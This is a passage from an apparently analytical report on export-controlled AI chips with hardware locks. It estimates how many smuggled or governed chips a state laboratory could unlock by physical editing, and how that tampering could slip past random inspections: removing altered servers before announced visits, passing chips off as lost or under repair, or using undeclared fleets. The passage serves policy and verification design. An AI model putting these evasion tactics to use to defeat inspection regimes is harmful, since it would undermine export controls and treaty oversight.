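The figure for growth in capacity for running agents comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and covers a single year. The data-centre trend is also from Epoch AI. Growth may slow, and there is some evidence that it already has, but Epoch AI says the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. If the doubling time rose to 18 months, the limit would double to about 17,300.

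Halving the benefit every nine months makes sense for a state that wants to keep up with leading developers. A state that only wants to run a stolen model for its own analysts would not see that decline, because the chips would still do the same work.

The three values of t give thresholds of 4,000, 8,000 and 8,700 working chips. All three are multiples of the same assumed 154 chips a week, so their closeness does not independently confirm the result.

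### How many chips a state could gather

The chips smuggled so far have no locks, but estimates of their number indicate how many governed chips a state might one day collect against the exporter's wishes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

Epoch AI based this range on two estimates. The first starts with the diversion of about 157,000 chips from lawful supply chains, as alleged in indictments and press reports, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the sales of each. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The greatest uncertainty in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

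A laboratory's workload depends on the number of physical chips, not their computing power. Converting from H100-equivalents, Epoch AI gives a median of 466,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 211,000 to about 1.09 million. The average smuggled chip has the computing power of 1.4 H100s because the 2025 shipments included many Blackwells.

Other estimates are lower but within the same range. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated 378,000 through 2025, according to Epoch AI's comparison. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would provide, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the think tank's method.

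Estimates of China's total computing power need more conversion because they include rented chips that the state cannot physically open. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of supply and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.03 million of these are in other countries, where Chinese customers rent them over the internet. Excluding them leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

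| Chips in China | H100-equivalents | Physical chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foreign, bought legally | 460,000 | 1.97 million |
| Foreign, smuggled | 452,000 | 378,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 2.45 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | 4.8 million |

The physical counts for legal and domestic chips are sums of ChinaTalk's figures for each model. Unlike the count for smuggled chips, these counts are higher than their totals in H100-equivalents, because most of the chips are weaker than an H100. About 1.5 million of them are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules and which count as 0.15 H100-equivalents each. Chinese-made chips would not contain a control required by the United States, so the largest relevant stock would be about 2.3 million foreign chips, if all of them had locks.

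A second ChinaTalk article with the same title estimates the total from demand and also gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two writers compared results only after finishing. But the second estimate depends heavily on its assumption that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

Epoch AI's figures are a better check on the number of chips actually in China. Its smuggling report says that 660,000 H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. With ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million, that share would be a little over 1 million. Adding the smuggled 660,000 gives about 1.7 million, close to ChinaTalk's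 1.8 million.

### Fleets of 10,000, 100,000 and 660,000

The table shows how the base-case laboratory, which can start work on 225 chips a week, would handle fleets of several sizes. The last column discounts each delivery with a nine-month halving time and leaves out identification.

| Fleet of governed chips | Time to process | Working chips delivered | Worth in first-day chips |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
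| 10,000 | 44 weeks | 6,840 | 4,700 |
| 100,000 | 8.5 years | 68,400 | 8,700 |
| 466,000 | 40 years | 319,000 | 8,700 |
| 660,000 | 56 years | 451,000 | 8,700 |

The 466,000 chips correspond to Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Someone who mistook H100-equivalents for chips would use the last row and overestimate the work by more than 16 years.

With 10,000 chips, repeating the attack on each chip already takes longer than a 26-week search for the attack, but the state unlocks most of the chips within a year. With 100,000, it unlocks most of them too late to matter in a race. The state would also never have 68,400 working chips at one time, because wear would limit its stock to the 16,000 to 40,000 estimated earlier.

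No state would run the same laboratory for 40 years, and practice or expansion would shorten the longer times. To deliver 100,000 working chips in one year, a laboratory with base-case hours and survival rates would need:

- 134 instruments and about 750 specialists, roughly 340 of them editors;
- between 200 and 500 polishing machines;
- 146,000 chip starts, of which it would ruin 46,000.

At $75,000 a chip, the ruined chips would cost about $3.5 billion. The 134 instruments are more than China is estimated to buy in two and a half years, counting FIB-SEMs of all kinds. The laboratory would be a third larger than the one in the high case, which was already five years away. Even with a laboratory this large, the state would lose some of the chips' value to delay, because chips delivered evenly over a year are worth an average of 65% of their full value.

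Processing all 466,000 chips in a year would take about 2,400 specialists and about 430 instruments, which is more than the world's estimated annual output of FIB-SEMs.

The model of chip matters as much as the number. ChinaTalk counts Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A year's output of 8,000 chips would therefore provide 20,000 H100-equivalents if all were B200s, but only 1,200 if all were H20s. Unlocking either chip takes roughly the same labour, so a state would start with its most powerful chips. It might still unlock some H20s, because their high memory bandwidth makes them better at running trained AI models than their H100-equivalent figure implies.

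The base-case laboratory would need five years to accumulate 100,000 H100-equivalents if it unlocked only B200s. That was the capacity of the largest AI data centre in September 2024. If the largest centre's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would double about eight times during those five years.

### Low, middle and high cases

The low case below combines the smallest of the three laboratories described earlier with the least favorable hours and survival rates. The middle case is the base case. The high case combines the largest laboratory with base-case hours and survival rates, since little published evidence supports better ones.

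| | Low | Middle | High | Origin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Instruments | 4 | 20 | 100 | Assumed, guided by market data |
| Specialists | 15 | 60 | 560 | Assumed |
| Specialist hours per start | 27 | 8 | 8 | Low: borrowed from other chips. Others: assumed |
| Yield | 28% | 68% | 68% | Assumed |
| Working chips per week | 5 | 154 | 1,440 | Calculated |
| Threshold, 26 weeks of research | 120 | 4,000 | 37,000 | Calculated |
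| Threshold, one-year deadline | 240 | 8,000 | 75,000 | Calculated |
| Limit from loss of value | 260 | 8,700 | 81,000 | Calculated |

The high thresholds are about 300 times the low ones, mostly because the number of specialists rises by a factor of 37 from the low case to the high one. Hours per start account for a factor of 3.4 and yield for a factor of 2.4. The number of instruments has to rise with the number of specialists.

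No row of the table is based on a measurement of an accelerator. The only hint that the middle laboratory is a realistic size comes from EAG Laboratories' *Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable*, which refers to dedicated teams that run "thousands of circuit edit hours/months". The wording is ambiguous, but if it means thousands of hours a month, it is comparable to the base case of about 3,900 instrument hours a month.

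The thresholds leave out build time, which is longer for larger laboratories. Suppose a state already holds the governed chips on the day it decides to build, and capacity elsewhere doubles every nine months. The high-case laboratory opens after five years, when the chips have about 1% of their original value. All its later work is worth about 800 chips delivered on the day of the decision. The middle laboratory opens after two years, and its work is worth about 1,400 such chips. The smallest laboratory would do work worth about 1,100 if it opened after nine months and achieved base-case hours and survival rates.

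A very large laboratory therefore makes little sense for a fleet the state already has. It makes more sense if the state expects to keep receiving new governed chips for years and thinks its procedure will work on them.

The table also assumes that one edit unlocks a chip. If each chip needed 1,000 one-hour edits, the middle laboratory would deliver only about 30 chips a year at the 99.9% success rate used earlier. So the number of edits could change the threshold about as much as everything else in the table combined, and it is the input that a chip designer controls.

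### A lower limit for secret work

A state that wants to keep buying chips lawfully, or to stay in a treaty, has to avoid discovery as well as work quickly. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calls such a state a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of an owner's chips for evidence of forbidden training runs. Sampling can also reveal physical alterations.

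If the state has altered a share f of its fleet and inspectors examine n chips at random, the probability that they find at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1% and n at 300, P is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, as in the earlier example of a sabotaged production run. P depends on the altered share and the sample size, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. If the altered share were 0.1%, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same confidence.

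The base-case laboratory would take six and a half weeks to unlock 1,000 chips, or 1% of a fleet of 100,000. A state that accepted a 50% chance of discovery could alter about 230 chips before an inspection of 300 chips. If it accepted only a 5% chance, it could alter 17, which is less than a day's output. Repeated inspections lower these numbers. If the state altered 100 chips, one inspection would have a 26% chance of catching it, and four would have a 70% chance.

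Secrecy also limits the number of staff. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company could trust only a few employees with such work, while a state might involve hundreds. The 60 specialists in the base case are within the state's limit, but the 750 needed for 100,000 chips a year probably are not. The laboratory would also have to explain its ruined chips, about 3,700 a year in the base case.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the US government pick chips by serial number and require the owner to bring them to a nearby American post for inspection, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that does not arrive would trigger an investigation. The aim is to show that chips have not left an approved country, but the checks would also catch chips that were disassembled at the time. The base-case laboratory holds about 450 chips at any moment, so a request for 300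 random chips from a fleet of 100,000 would have a 74% chance of including at least one of them.

### Alterations that inspectors cannot see

All these probabilities assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 78% when 1% of the fleet is altered. A larger sample does not help if they recognise none.

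Some attacks leave more visible traces than others. A die that has lost 0.7 millimetres of silicon is easy to recognise once the cooler is off. An edit through the full thickness of the die leaves only a small pit, which a careful laboratory might fill. Reading a key with a laser may leave no mark on the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend enclosures that show whether they have been opened. They concede that attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think this would be difficult to do undetected on a large share of a data centre's accelerators.

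### Announced inspections and hidden chips

The sampling formula also requires that every chip, altered or not, has the same chance of being selected. With advance notice, the owner could break this condition by removing the altered chips before the inspectors came. A thousand altered chips fit in 125 eight-chip servers. Once those servers were gone, neither a sample of 300 nor a sample of 30,000 would find an altered chip.

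*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections at short notice and at random times, with inspectors choosing chips by their unique identifiers. Choosing by identifier prevents the owner from presenting a clean chip in place of an altered one, as long as the laboratory cannot copy an identifier onto another chip. The paper also suggests video surveillance of data centres, storage sites and transport, which might record the removal of 125 servers.

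Even a surprise inspection covers only the chips on the inspectors' list. If a state declares 100,000 chips and unlocks a separate, smuggled fleet, every declared chip can pass inspection while the laboratory works at full speed. Shavit's plan therefore includes tracking chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up an undeclared stock. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use and that governments might not be able to find some of them. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips suggests that the number of untracked chips has since grown large enough to supply any fleet considered here except the largest.

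Owners can also hide chips that are on the list. Petrie and Aarne note that a company could report a limited number of altered chips as "lost". Repairs would provide a better excuse. If each chip needs repair every two to five years and is away for two weeks each time, between 770 and 1,900 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are away at any time. The base-case laboratory's total of 450 chips is well below that number. To prevent this, inspectors would have to examine chips when they return from repair and collect the ones that owners write off.
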